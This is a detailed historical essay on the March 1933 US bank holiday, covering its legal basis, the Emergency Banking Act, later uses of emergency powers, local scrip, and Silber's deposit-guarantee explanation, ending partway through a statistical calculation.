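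He helped to write the order anyway. Awalt credits him and Wyatt with two drafts, and according to the minutes, Chester Morrill, the Board's secretary, and a Treasury lawyer named Harlan also worked on the text. On 3 March officials also prepared a joint resolution, in case Congress could act that night. With it, the order would not have relied on the 1917 Act alone, but the Senate adjourned without acting on it.

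Roosevelt came to the same statute through an aide, whom he had asked to look for wartime powers that might be used against the Depression. The search turned up Wyatt's memorandum. Homer Cummings, the incoming Attorney General, missed most of the inauguration because he was reading the Act's legislative history. Roosevelt wrote in his diary that his advisers had considered and rejected forty-eight ways of dealing with the crisis before Cummings reported in favour of the 1917 law. In an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), Frances Perkins, the new Secretary of Labor, recalled that the legal problems were "very considerable" and that lawyers came in to explain them to the Cabinet.

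Cummings approved the draft, but there is no sign that he had found anything in the statute that Mitchell had missed. Unlike Hoover, whom Mitchell had advised, Roosevelt could promise that Congress would back a closure, because his party controlled the new Congress and he had the power to summon it.

### The proclamations of 6 and 9 March

Roosevelt (1933), in *Proclamations*, blamed the emergency on withdrawals for hoarding and on currency speculation abroad, and said that depositors needed "a period of respite". He cited section 5(b) and quoted it up to the word "currency", replacing the rest with asterisks. The next words in the 1917 text cover transfers of credit but exclude domestic transactions. The omission removed the words that most clearly counted against the order, though lawyers often quote only the part of a text they are relying on.

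The closure was to last from Monday 6 March to Thursday 9 March, both days included. (Awalt's memoir wrongly has it starting on 4 March.) During those four days no bank could do any of the following, unless the Treasury allowed it:

- pay out or transfer gold, silver or currency, or do anything else that might help people hoard it
- pay out deposits
- make loans
- deal in foreign exchange or transfer credit abroad
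- carry on any other banking business

Roosevelt's proclamation defined "banking institutions" broadly enough to include the Federal Reserve Banks, trust companies, savings banks, building and loan associations, credit unions, and any person in the business of taking deposits or making loans. In it, he warned that wilful violations were punishable under the 1917 Act by a fine of up to $10,000 and, for individuals, up to ten years in prison.

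With the President's approval, the Treasury Secretary could let any or all banks carry out any of their usual functions. He could also allow or require the issue of clearinghouse certificates and other paper claims on bank assets. Finally, he could let banks take new deposits into special trust accounts. Customers could draw on these freely because the bank had to keep the money separate, either as cash, on deposit at a Reserve Bank, or in federal debt. Because the ban covered everything at first, the drafters did not have to decide before 1 a.m. on Monday which payments were essential. The Treasury could do that during the week.

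On the evening of 9 March Roosevelt extended the closure, keeping the first proclamation in force "until further proclamation by the President". Silber describes this as a three-day extension, but the order set no end date. The extension turned out to last three days for the first banks to reopen, which stayed shut on 10, 11 and 12 March.

The wording also changed how the closure would end. The first proclamation would have lapsed, and every bank that state law allowed to open could then have opened. Under the second, a bank stayed closed until it received permission to open. On 10 March Roosevelt signed an executive order giving the Treasury Secretary power to permit member banks to reopen. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis sent its banks the text the same day in a circular titled *Banking Holiday of 1933* (1933). A member bank without a licence remained under the March prohibition.

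### Approval after the fact

Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act a few hours before the extension. The House debated it for forty minutes. The Senate approved it about three hours later, before the bill had been printed, and Roosevelt signed it at 8.30 p.m.

The text is in the U.S. Congress's *Public Laws of the Seventy-Third Congress of the United States of America* (1933). Title I dealt with the President's authority, and the later titles with reorganising banks and supplying them with capital and currency. In section 1 of Title I, Congress "approved and confirmed" everything the President and the Treasury Secretary had done under section 5(b) since 4 March, and anything they might do under it in future. Section 2 replaced the text of section 5(b).

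| | Section 5(b) before 9 March 1933 | Section 5(b) after 9 March 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| When the President could use it | Not stated, in a wartime act | In war, or in any other national emergency he declared |
| Gold, silver and currency | Export, earmarking, hoarding and melting | The same |
| Credit and payments | Transfers of credit, except for purely domestic transactions | Transfers of credit between banks, and payments by banks |
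| Securities and property | Transfers involving foreign countries | Not mentioned |

Section 4 added a power that did not depend on the 1917 Act. During an emergency proclaimed by the President, no member bank could do any business except as the Treasury Secretary allowed, and each day of violation counted as a separate offence.

The Congressional Research Service reads the amendment as recognizing that Roosevelt's original authority had been limited. Congress added words covering peacetime emergencies and dropped the exclusion of domestic transactions, which addressed the two weakest points in the legal case for the 6 March order. This supports that reading, although legislatures sometimes amend a law just to remove doubt.

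Congress's approval arguably cured the original defect, because Congress could have closed the banks itself by statute. The Constitution gives it authority over money and interstate commerce, and a legislature can generally approve afterwards what it could have authorised beforehand. Roosevelt also went to Congress quickly. He called the special session on 5 March, before he closed the banks, and limited the federal closure to four days, so that it would have ended on the night Congress met if Congress had done nothing.

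Retroactive approval probably could not make it a crime to have opened a bank before the approval passed, because the Constitution forbids Congress to criminalize an act after someone has done it. If Roosevelt had no authority to close the banks on 7 March, a banker who opened that day committed no federal crime under the proclamation, and a law passed on 9 March could not change that. For almost four days, the closure may therefore have depended on bankers choosing to obey it. They had good reason to, because their states had already closed or restricted most of them, and a bank that opened while the others stayed closed would have faced the run by itself.

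The argument against retroactive approval is that it encourages presidents to act first, by showing them that a doubtful reading of a statute could become good law if Congress approved it afterward. By 9 March Congress could no longer choose between closing the banks and keeping them open. It could approve what Roosevelt had done, or let the banks open the next morning with no new supply of cash and no way to keep the bad ones shut. Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania said he was so impressed by the necessity of the case that he would not even mention his objections. A vote taken under that pressure is weak evidence that Congress would have agreed if asked beforehand.

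When Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940, Roosevelt again used section 5(b), this time to freeze Danish and Norwegian assets in the United States. Some government lawyers thought the section covered bank transfers but not securities, which the 1933 amendment had left out. Within four weeks Congress amended the section again, approving the freeze and adding securities.

Both arguments can be true. The approval probably gave the closure a sound legal basis from 9 March, and it may also have taught presidents a bad lesson. Congress would very likely have approved the closure in advance, given how readily it agreed four days later. It is much less clear that Congress would have agreed to a permanent peacetime power over payments if it had had a week to think. Members did not need to decide on that power the same night to reopen the banks, and it had the longest-lasting consequences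 of anything in Title I.

### The emergency that nobody ended

The Treasury's control over individual banks ended gradually. At the end of the year, Roosevelt released banks outside the Federal Reserve System from the March orders in *Proclamation 2070* (1933). By then the Treasury had acted on every member bank's request for a licence. New member banks still needed individual Treasury licences until 31 December 1945, when a general licence covered them all.

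In April 1947, President Harry Truman ended the licensing of member banks with *Amending Proclamations March 6 and March 9 1933 and Executive Order*. He left the emergency in force, along with the rules against paying out gold without permission and against letting customers withdraw currency to hoard it.

Officials knew the emergency was still in force. In a February 1947 memorandum (filed with a letter from the Board's secretary, Carpenter 1952), Federal Reserve staff called section 4 of the 1933 Act "practically obsolete" and saw no good reason to keep it. But the President had just listed it among the laws he wanted to retain, and the staff advised the Board not to make an issue of it. The Board did want to keep section 5(b), because the government was using it to control foreign assets and enemy property, and the Board's own consumer credit rules were based on it.

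Presidents kept finding new uses for the section. In July 1941 Roosevelt used it to freeze Japan's assets. After the Korean War broke out, Truman declared another emergency in 1950 and imposed sanctions on China and North Korea, and later presidents imposed them on Cuba and Vietnam too. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson relied on Truman's emergency declaration to limit the export of American capital.

Three years later Richard Nixon declared an emergency and put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports. He did not cite section 5(b) directly, but when a zipper importer sued for a refund, his lawyers relied on the section, which Roosevelt had used to stop people from hoarding cash. The first court held that it did not authorize the surcharge. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1975, holding that Congress had granted the President extremely broad authority.

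In 1973 a Senate committee led by Frank Church and Charles Mathias began looking for a way to end Truman's 1950 emergency. When its members asked for copies of every emergency declaration, they were shocked to learn that four were still in force. The oldest was Roosevelt's, from March 1933. The committee also found 470 provisions of federal law that a president could use after declaring an emergency.

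Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended most of the effects of the four old declarations and set rules for new ones. A president now has to send the declaration to Congress, name the statutes he intends to use, and report on what he does with them. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, and Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution.

The 1976 Act at first exempted section 5(b), because the sanctions on communist countries had no other legal basis. Congress provided that basis the next year in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President control many economic transactions to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Congress then limited section 5(b) to wartime. Neither law would now cover a purely domestic bank run in peacetime.

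Roosevelt's two proclamations remained formally in force until December 1982, when the Treasury terminated them as long obsolete. The power over member banks in section 4 of the 1933 Act is still in the United States Code, and PocketLaw's *Emergency limitations and restrictions on business of members of Federal Reserve System* reproduces the text. Under that wording, a president could still proclaim an emergency and close every member bank. The Congressional Research Service's 1996 conclusion that the 1933 legislation was no longer a source of emergency power is right about section 5(b) but too broad for the Act as a whole.

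### The Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs

The courts have recently read the 1977 Act more narrowly than the appeals court read its predecessor in 1975. In 2025 President Donald Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and argued that the Act therefore allowed him to impose tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act did not allow him to impose them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the Court's opinion (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026).

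The central question was what Congress meant by giving the President power to "regulate" imports. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that a power to regulate imports does not necessarily include it, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. The vote was six to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs* (2026).

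This reasoning would not by itself have defeated the bank holiday, because a closure is a prohibition rather than a tax, and section 5(b) expressly allowed the President to prohibit certain transactions. But judges who read an emergency statute this closely would probably have asked how a power over gold, hoarding and foreign exchange allowed Roosevelt to stop an Ohio bank from making a loan in Ohio. Congress did not approve Trump's tariffs, but it approved the closure within four days, so Roosevelt never had to answer that question.

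### What an expiry date would have changed

A fixed end date for the closure itself would have been a mistake. If the 9 March proclamation had expired for every bank on, say, 20 March, the unsound banks that the Treasury had refused to license could have opened that morning, unless some other authority kept them shut. Their depositors would have known the date and had good reason to try to withdraw their money before others did. Keeping the closure open-ended and reopening banks one at a time avoided this.

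Congress set no end date for the widened section 5(b), although it put time limits on other emergency powers it granted around the same time. Couzens's resolution, passed on 25 February 1933, gave the Comptroller special powers over national banks for six months, which the President could extend only once, for another six. The Emergency Banking Act itself gave the Reserve Banks a temporary lending power that ended on 3 March 1934 and could be extended by no more than a year.

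If it had used the same date, the President's peacetime power would have ended by March 1935. This would hardly have affected the banks, since the Treasury had dealt with all the licence requests before the end of 1933. Roosevelt's gold orders also relied on the section, and any still needed would have required another legal basis. The wartime freezes would probably still have gone ahead, because Congress readily expanded the power in 1940 and 1941.

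The largest effect would have come after 1945. Without a standing peacetime power, Truman would have needed a new law for his sanctions, and Johnson for his limits on capital exports. Congress might well have approved the sanctions during the Korean War, but it would have had to vote on them, and probably vote again when they expired.

An expiry date can also fail to end emergency controls if the government can continue them under another power. The law behind many of the export controls on the Soviet bloc had to be renewed periodically, and Congress let it lapse four times between 1972 and 1976. Each time, Nixon or his successor, Gerald Ford, treated the lapse as an emergency and kept the controls in force under section 5(b). One congressman complained that this left the administration with no incentive to press for renewal.

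The yearly expiry in the 1976 Act has a different weakness, because the President can renew an emergency himself. A Congressional Research Service chart by Casey and Wilhelm (2022) shows 40 national emergencies in force in April of that year, 37 of them citing the 1977 Act. Casey and Rennack (2024) report in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* that presidents' use of the 1977 Act has led some people to doubt that its oversight provisions are strong enough. The February 1933 resolution set a stricter limit, under which the power ended after one extension unless Congress voted for it again.

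## Payments that continued while the banks were closed

The Treasury wrote the exceptions to the closure in the week after the proclamation of 6 March. Awalt recalled that Arthur Ballantine and James Douglas, who had stayed on from Hoover's Treasury, ran most of this work with help from his own office and the Federal Reserve Board. By the end of March the Treasury had issued 32 regulations and 13 rulings interpreting them. The texts are in *Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents*.

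### What banks could still do

| Date | What the Treasury allowed |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Making change; access to safe-deposit boxes; cashing federal government checks; accepting loan repayments; paying out cash needed to ship food and animal feed; taking new deposits into separate accounts |
| 7 March | Payments for food, medicine, relief, wages and other costs of keeping people employed; handing over securities held for customers; managing trusts and estates; clearinghouse certificates, but not before 10 March without special consent |
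| 8 March | Payments for seed and fertiliser for immediate use, and for cotton that mills needed to keep running |
| 10 March | Help from banks in one town to banks in another for essential payments; Reserve Bank loans to employers for wages; payment of checks written before 6 March, by transfer between accounts at the same bank |
| 11 March | Buying new federal debt; exchanging one piece of loan collateral for another |

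On Monday 6 March a customer could change a $20 bill, open a safe-deposit box or pay off a loan, but could not draw cash from an ordinary account unless it was for shipping food or feed. The new separate accounts helped only people who still had cash coming in. A shopkeeper who had $500 in the bank when it closed and took in $50 in cash on Tuesday could deposit the $50 and withdraw it whenever he liked, while the $500 stayed frozen.

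The exception for wages and necessities came on Tuesday and was much broader. It let a bank do whatever was "absolutely necessary" for these purposes, as far as its own situation allowed, so a bank without cash could still make no payments. The Treasury therefore let the Reserve Banks supply limited amounts of cash to member banks. To get it, a bank had to report how much cash it already held, explain why it needed more, and hand over all its gold.

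After Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, an employer with federal bonds to pledge could also borrow money for wages directly from a Reserve Bank. The Reserve Banks opened for these loans on Saturday 11 March.

The bank made the first decision in doubtful cases. It could ask its district's Reserve Bank, which passed the question to the Treasury if no earlier ruling covered it. A state bank also had to obey its own state's restrictions, which could be tighter. The Treasury warned that it would hold banks and their officers to "the spirit and purpose as well as the letter" of the rules. Bankers risked prosecution if they paid a hoarder but only an angry customer if they turned away a genuine employer, so the rules probably made cautious bankers too strict.

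The rulings show how hard it would have been to write a complete list on the night of 5 March. The Treasury had to rule that livestock on the way to slaughter counted as food and that pensions counted as essential payments. It referred cigar makers who needed cash for tax stamps to the tax collector. On 14 March it was still ruling on young trees and shrubs that would die if nobody paid for them.

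Even a payment for a good purpose could be unfair to other depositors. *This is not United States Currency*, by the political scientist Loren Gatch, gives an example from Oklahoma, where the governor closed the banks on the evening of 1 March. Two days later, the state legislature got a $12,000 advance from the Oklahoma City Clearing House for its own salaries. Large depositors protested and threatened to sue if the banks released any more money for payrolls. Their objection was reasonable, because an employer who withdrew wages from a bank that later proved insolvent would have recovered that money at the other depositors' expense. Awalt had refused to open Detroit's banks for the same reason when the depositor was Henry Ford.

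Closing the banks before writing the exceptions gave depositors no time to withdraw their money before the rules took effect. But it also caused a few days of confusion for people trying to make their own arrangements. Businessmen in Oklahoma City spent the weekend organising a substitute currency, but on Monday morning they postponed issuing it because the Treasury had announced that it would allow wage payments.

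The exceptions for food and wages were always meant to be temporary, and they ended on 18 March, when most of the banking system was open again. Roosevelt had told Congress on 9 March that it was unthinkable to let "the strangulation of banking facilities" continue.

### Shop credit and scrip

The country had plenty of cash, but some was in the vaults of closed banks, hoarders held much of the rest, and some people had only notes too large to spend.

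Blake's *Take Care of the Pence* (1933) described the shortage of change in New York. By the second day, people with coins were buying dollar bills for 95 cents. Taxi drivers learned to check that a passenger had change before setting off. A film actor had withdrawn $30,000 before the closure but kept telegraphing his manager for money, because he had taken it all in thousand-dollar bills. Blake was writing to amuse and repeated some stories as hearsay, but the shortage was real enough for the Treasury to address it in its first regulation.

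Most merchants gave credit or took personal checks they could not yet cash, according to Financial History, and many accepted streetcar tokens. Large New York department stores advertised for new charge customers, and one offered home delivery of cooked meals on credit. In Oklahoma City, grocers sold employers books of coupons to give to their workers, and the employers deducted the value from wages. Utilities there waived penalties for late payment.

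The Post Office ran its own savings bank, and bankers in Oklahoma complained that it took deposits from them. Roosevelt's proclamation did not name post offices among the institutions it closed, and the Treasury's regulations did not mention them. It is unclear how much people relied on post offices during the week.

Many towns also used scrip, private or local paper used in place of money when cash is short. Bristow, an Oklahoma oil town, had one of the simplest schemes. On Friday 3 March its merchants set up a "scrip bank" and approved a first issue of $2,000 for the next day. A worker with a payroll check that no bank would cash could exchange it there for certificates worth between 25 cents and $10, and spend them in local shops. The scrip bank kept the check and could collect on it when the banks reopened. If the employer's bank never reopened, someone in Bristow would have to bear the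 loss.

In nearby Seminole, fifty merchants and businessmen agreed in advance to back the scrip. Oklahoma City's businessmen set up a trust that was collectively responsible for redeeming its scrip, and a firm that wanted scrip had to let the trust check its bank balance.

Other issuers promised goods or services. The *Ponca City News* printed $1,400 in certificates that it would accept for advertising and subscriptions. A creamery in Seminole paid farmers in certificates that merchants could use to buy its milk and cream. A newspaper or creamery could redeem its scrip even if its bank never reopened, but the scrip was useful only to people who wanted what the issuer sold or knew someone who did. The city of Guthrie instead paid 43 workers more than $4,000 in one-dollar warrants, which were orders on the city treasury.

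On 6 March, Governor William Murray of Oklahoma attacked Oklahoma City's scrip plan, reminding people that coal companies had once paid miners in scrip that was good only at overpriced company stores. The city's main newspaper, which was involved in the plan, replied that the new scrip was redeemable in money. The trust had printed $600,000 in scrip and released the first $34,500 on 8 March. More than 140 firms agreed to accept it. The streetcar company, which had been desperate for cash to pay its workers, took $9,000 in scrip.

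### The plan for clearinghouse certificates

Banks in the largest cities prepared something closer to a national substitute for cash. Officials had considered the idea as early as 15 February, the day after Michigan's banks closed, in the memorandum *Proposed Plan for the Issuance of Secured or Unsecured Bank Scrip* (1933). On 4 March the New York Clearing House announced that it would issue certificates when its banks reopened. According to *Clearinghouse Certificates during the Great Depression* (Thies, 2020), a company in the Bronx worked round the clock to print up to $200 million of them, in denominations from $1 to $50. Bankers in Boston, Chicago, Philadelphia and other cities also ordered certificates.

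Under such a plan, a bank would pledge some of its loans or bonds to the clearinghouse, receive certificates worth somewhat less, and pay those out in place of cash. Oklahoma City's clearinghouse planned to issue 75 cents in certificates for each dollar of approved assets, but the city's banks could not agree on who would be liable if a bank failed. Sound banks would be guaranteeing weak ones if all of them stood behind every certificate. If each bank was liable only for its own, the public would have to judge which banks were good, which depositors had been unable to do in February.

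The officials drafting the reopening plan also considered scrip first. Awalt records that on Monday 6 March Ogden Mills suggested that reopened banks use it where necessary. Emanuel Goldenweiser, an economist on the Federal Reserve Board's staff, answered that the Federal Reserve was already equipped to issue currency and should do so. Congress adopted this approach on 9 March, allowing the Reserve Banks to issue emergency currency against a bank's sound assets.

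A country banker in Oklahoma asked why, if there was enough credit behind scrip to make people accept it, banks could not take the same credit to the Reserve Banks and get real currency. Until 9 March the legal limits on Reserve Bank lending were the main obstacle. People could spend the new currency anywhere in the country. It also moved the risk of doubtful assets from neighbouring banks to the Reserve Banks, though it did not make those assets any safer.

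Federal Reserve officials also feared that widespread scrip would encourage reckless monetary experiments. This fear looks exaggerated. Gatch argues in *Local Money in the United States during the Great Depression* that people issued scrip to solve particular local problems, not because they had a theory about what was wrong with the national currency.

Thies argues that the government blocked a remedy that had worked in earlier panics. He writes that the Treasury called representatives of several clearinghouses to Washington, apparently approved their plans, and then refused to let them go ahead. That may well be right about the large city issues, but the Treasury did not ban certificates completely. On 9 March it announced that it had no objection to them where local conditions made them necessary, and that its permission of 7 March still stood. Gatch counts fifteen clearinghouse issues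 across the country, including one in Kay County, Oklahoma. Woodin did forbid New York State's separate plan to issue scrip through a new state corporation. Once the Act had passed, most banks had little reason to print certificates, since they could get real currency for the same assets.

### What the closed week cost

The best-documented harm was to wages, and much of it came before the national closure. Saturday 4 March was payday for many workers, and in Oklahoma City many payrolls went unpaid because the state had already shut the banks. The streetcar company, which owed its workers about $17,500, gave them five dollars each from the fares it had collected. In Sapulpa, people short of cash withdrew their water meter deposits from the city.

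Trade suffered too, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. New York's theatres had trouble filling seats until they began to accept checks payable after the holiday, and the city's police courts let people postpone their fines. Small shopkeepers fared worse than department stores because they had no credit departments and could not lend to every passer-by. Blake thought the mood in the streets was almost cheerful, but added that the holiday was a desperately trying time for many people.

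Small towns could organise scrip faster than cities. Bristow approved its first issue in one evening, while Oklahoma City's backers rewrote their plan over a weekend and then held back under pressure from the governor. But people could not use scrip to pay bills outside the community that issued it. Southwestern Bell, the telephone company, would not commit to accepting Oklahoma City's scrip because it had obligations elsewhere, and chain-owned gas stations hesitated to take scrip when local ones were willing. Towns without a clearinghouse also waited at least two days longer than the Reserve Bank cities for their banks to reopen.

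Farm families were probably the least affected by the closure because they had so little money in banks. The editor of an Oklahoma farm paper observed that many of them had no bank account and lived on what was in the smokehouse and cellar.

There is no reliable national figure for wages unpaid, sales lost or hardship caused during the week. Even the amount of scrip is uncertain. Financial History (2019) cites an estimate by Gatch that as much as $14 billion in scrip, in today's money, was in circulation by 1933, but that estimate covers scrip from the whole Depression. Thies counts 3,138 kinds of Depression scrip in collectors' catalogues, only 28 percent of them from banks and clearinghouses. The count shows the variety of issuers, but not how much scrip they issued or how much of it dates from March. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2025), in *Fighting "Fear Itself"*, note that little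 is known about how the payment systems resumed.

Even a better count of losses in March 1933 would not separate the losses caused by Roosevelt's closure from those caused by earlier ones. Depositors in Detroit had already gone twenty days without a bank when he closed the country's remaining banks, and most other states had already closed or restricted theirs. Many of the same payrolls would have gone unpaid if he had done nothing.

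## The explanation from a government guarantee

On Monday 13 March 1933, when the first licensed banks opened, people lined up to deposit cash. Silber, a finance professor at New York University, argues that this was because the government had in effect insured every deposit in the reopened banks, without limit. No statute promised this, but in his account the Emergency Banking Act of 9 March let the Federal Reserve create cash against almost any bank asset, Roosevelt promised to cover the losses, and enough people understood that this made their deposits safe.

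### A bill that few members had read

Officials from both administrations drafted the Act, and both parties in Congress supported it. On the evening of 8 March, leaders of both parties met at the White House and agreed, almost without reservation, to pass the bill by midnight the next day. Senator Carter Glass described the meeting during the debate (Congressional Record, 1933). Many members had no chance to read the bill before voting, according to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*.

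In the House, a clerk read the bill aloud. The parties split forty minutes of debate equally, and members could not offer amendments. Louis McFadden of Pennsylvania, who controlled the Republicans' time, said he first learned the bill's contents from the clerk's reading. Less than four hours earlier, Robert Luce of Massachusetts had introduced his own bill on preferred stock for banks, without knowing that the government's bill covered the same thing. The Republican leader, Bertrand Snell, told his party that the house was burning down and that the President should have what he asked for. The House passed the bill on a voice vote. Ernest Lundeen of Minnesota complained in the record that fifteen members had stood to demand a roll call, which was too few to get one.

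Senators had a few copies of a confidential committee print. Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan said he had first seen the text two hours before he spoke, but he voted for the bill, which passed 73 to 7. Awalt, the only witness before the Senate's banking committee, had testified that about 5,300 national banks could open with the Act but only 2,600 without it.

Members of Congress did not think they were voting for deposit insurance. Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin, who voted no, said the bill did not guarantee deposits. Vandenberg would have preferred federal insurance for the sound part of each bank's assets, and a supporter in the House predicted that a separate insurance bill would follow soon. But La Follette also complained that the strong banks would get almost unlimited government support, which is close to what Silber means by a guarantee.

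### How a bank could turn its loans into cash

Title I of *An Act to provide relief in the existing national emergency in banking* (U.S. Congress, 1933) approved the closure and gave the President control over it. The next three titles dealt with the banks themselves.

Title II covered national banks that were not fit to open. The Comptroller of the Currency could appoint a conservator to preserve such a bank's assets until officials decided what to do with it. The conservator could pay all depositors the same percentage of their balances, using cash the Comptroller thought safe to release. He could also accept new deposits, which he had to keep separate from the bank's old debts. A plan to reorganise the bank needed the Comptroller's approval and, depending on the plan, the consent of creditors holding 75 percent of its debts, shareholders owning two-thirds of its stock, or both. The plan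 then also bound the creditors and shareholders who had not consented. Title II made a guarantee cheaper by keeping the banks likely to lose the most shut.

Title III of the Act dealt with bank capital. Bank shares were hard to sell in 1933, partly because their owners might have to pay in more money if the bank got into trouble. Preferred stock carried no such liability. If the Treasury Secretary thought a national or state bank needed capital, he could, with the President's approval, ask the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) to buy its preferred stock. The Act raised the RFC's borrowing limit by whatever amount this required.

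Under Title IV, which covered cash, a member bank that had run out of the approved types of asset could borrow from its Reserve Bank on its own promissory note, secured by anything the Reserve Bank found satisfactory. Glass, who disliked the provision but supported the bill, said banks could bring in their "cats and dogs." The interest rate had to be at least one percentage point above the Reserve Bank's highest ordinary rate.

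The Reserve Bank could then use these promissory notes to obtain Federal Reserve Bank Notes, an emergency currency exempt from the 40 percent gold requirement. It could issue this currency up to the full face value of any federal debt it deposited with the Treasury, or up to 90 percent of the estimated value of promissory notes and other commercial paper.

Suppose a sound bank has 10 in cash, 90 in good loans and 90 in deposits, and all its depositors want their money at once.

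1. The bank pays out its 10 in cash, and depositors still want 80.
2. It signs a promissory note for 80 to its Reserve Bank and pledges all its loans as security.
3. The Reserve Bank deposits that note with the Treasury and receives up to 72 in Federal Reserve Bank Notes.
4. The Reserve Bank adds 8 in ordinary currency and sends the bank the full 80.
5. The bank pays its remaining depositors. It owes the Reserve Bank 80, still owns 90 in loans and, ignoring interest, still has its capital of 10.

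If the Reserve Bank had issued all 80 as ordinary Federal Reserve notes, it would have needed 32 in gold to back them, but now it needs at most 3.2.

The second step depends on the Reserve Bank's willingness to lend. For every depositor to be paid, it has to advance 80 against 90 in loans, or about 89 cents on the dollar. If it lent less, some depositors would have to wait. The Act made a full guarantee possible, but each Reserve Bank could still refuse to provide it.

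If a bank's loans were really worth only 75, a Reserve Bank that lent it 80 would lose 5. If the RFC first bought preferred stock in the bank for 10, the bank would need to borrow only 70, and the RFC would bear the loss of 5. The depositors would get all their money either way.

State banks outside the Federal Reserve System could not use the new loans directly. Senator Huey Long of Louisiana warned that the bill would open the big banks and close the little ones. Glass replied that state banks could borrow from member banks, which could borrow from the Federal Reserve. The Senate rejected Long's amendment to let the President bring state banks into the System. Congress did not let the Reserve Banks lend directly to state banks until 24 March, according to *Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents*.

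### Roosevelt's promise to the Reserve Banks

The Reserve Banks had reason to hesitate because they were private corporations owned by their member banks and could lose a lot of money on a large loan to a bad bank. Emanuel Goldenweiser, the Federal Reserve Board's head of research, later wrote that their managers still thought like commercial bankers and worried about the Reserve Banks' own solvency.

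The directors of the New York Reserve Bank saw at once that the Act might commit them to covering banks' deposits. Their minutes, which Silber found in the bank's archives, describe the Reserve Banks as "in effect guarantors of the deposits of the reopened banks." The directors thought they had no legal duty to pay but a large moral responsibility.

On 11 March, Treasury Secretary William Woodin sent George Harrison, the head of the New York Fed, a telegram quoting the President. Roosevelt accepted that the Reserve Banks would probably lose money on some emergency loans. He said the federal government had an obligation to reimburse them and promised to ask Congress for the money. He was taking a political risk because Congress could refuse, but the risk was probably small, given how readily it had just passed the Act.

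The promise did not fully satisfy the New York directors. The next day they told Woodin that, until the government had taken legal responsibility, it should license banks only with their approval, because they would carry most of the burden. Woodin and Awalt also wanted the Reserve Banks to approve each reopening, because they thought a Reserve Bank would then have to back the bank completely if depositors came for their money. The Federal Reserve Board did not want the Reserve Banks to take on that responsibility, but the Treasury prevailed.

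### Whether depositors knew

The public did not know about the telegram, but newspapers reported something like a guarantee. On 11 March a *New York Times* headline read "Deposit Guarantee Seen in Bank Law," and the article attributed this view to government officials. Two days later the paper reported that some bankers believed the government now guaranteed deposits in reopened banks "not officially but morally." *The Wall Street Journal* explained that these banks could get the cash they needed from the Federal Reserve.

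Silber points out that the bankers' phrase resembles wording in the New York directors' minutes. Woodin had been one of those directors until 3 March and could easily have arranged a discreet leak. Silber admits there is no evidence that Woodin did. The resemblance proves little, since "moral" is an obvious word for an obligation that is not legally binding.

An obvious objection to Silber's explanation is that most depositors never read about a guarantee. Silber concedes that most Americans did not read the *Times*, but argues that they could take their lead from people who understood the law. Raymond Moley, who had worked on both the Act and Roosevelt's radio address of 12 March, wrote in 1939 that the government had set out to win over conservative business and banking leaders first, and the general public through them. Silber thinks the address served both audiences. Roosevelt told his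 listeners that the Reserve Banks could issue additional currency on good assets, so that reopened banks could meet every legitimate demand. Bankers and journalists could check that claim against the Act and would have objected if the Act had not supported it.

This answer is reasonable, since large depositors were the most likely to read the financial press and could do a bank the most damage by withdrawing their money. The radio audience also heard the promise of cash directly from the President, even if few people understood how Title IV worked. But Silber does not show that ordinary depositors learned of a guarantee from their bankers. Moley's account is evidence of what the government intended, but not that it succeeded. The newspaper reports show that some officials and bankers believed in an unofficial guarantee, but not how many depositors did.

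### The money that came back

The strongest evidence for Silber's explanation is how quickly people returned their cash. By 29 March they had brought back $1.18 billion of the $1.78 billion withdrawn in the four weeks to 8 March.

| Week ending | Currency in circulation | Share of the $1.78 billion rise reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | $7.25 billion | 0 percent |
| 15 March | $6.98 billion | 15 percent |
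| 22 March | $6.32 billion | 52 percent |
| 29 March | $6.07 billion | 66 percent |
| 26 April | $5.71 billion | 87 percent |
| 31 May | $5.53 billion | 97 percent |
| 14 June | $5.44 billion | 102 percent |

Seasonal variation does not explain the drop in currency in circulation, which never changed by more than about $0.11 billion over the same weeks of March in the three previous years. The Treasury had ordered reopened banks to refuse withdrawals they believed were for hoarding. That order may have kept some cash from leaving again, but it could not make anyone deposit money.

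So many people deposited money that the emergency currency soon looked unnecessary. The Treasury had begun printing up to $2 billion of it, but bankers told the *Times* that they would need only a small amount if deposits kept arriving. A believable guarantee should have this effect, because depositors who are sure they can get their money have no reason to withdraw it. However, depositors who trusted the bank examiners or Roosevelt would have behaved the same way, so the lack of demand for the new notes does not show which of these reassured them.

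The timing is another difficulty for Silber's explanation. More than half the hoarded money had come back by 22 March, two days before Congress let the Reserve Banks lend directly to state banks outside the System. If a guarantee brought the money back, member banks should probably have recovered deposits faster than other banks in those first days. The national currency totals cannot show whether they did.

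### The rise in share prices

Silber's other evidence is the 15.34 percent rise in the Dow Jones index between 3 March and 15 March, when the stock exchange reopened. He tested whether a rise that large could have been an ordinary fluctuation.

He first converted the rise to a continuously compounded return of 14.27 percent, which is the natural logarithm of 1.1534. Between Roosevelt's election and 3 March, the standard deviation of the index's daily returns, a measure of how much they typically varied, was 2.48 percent. Silber counted eight regular trading days between the two closing prices. If each day's return is independent of the others, the standard deviation over eight days is the daily figure multiplied by the square root of 8:

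14.27 ÷ (2.48 × √8) = 14.27 ÷ 7.01 = 2.03

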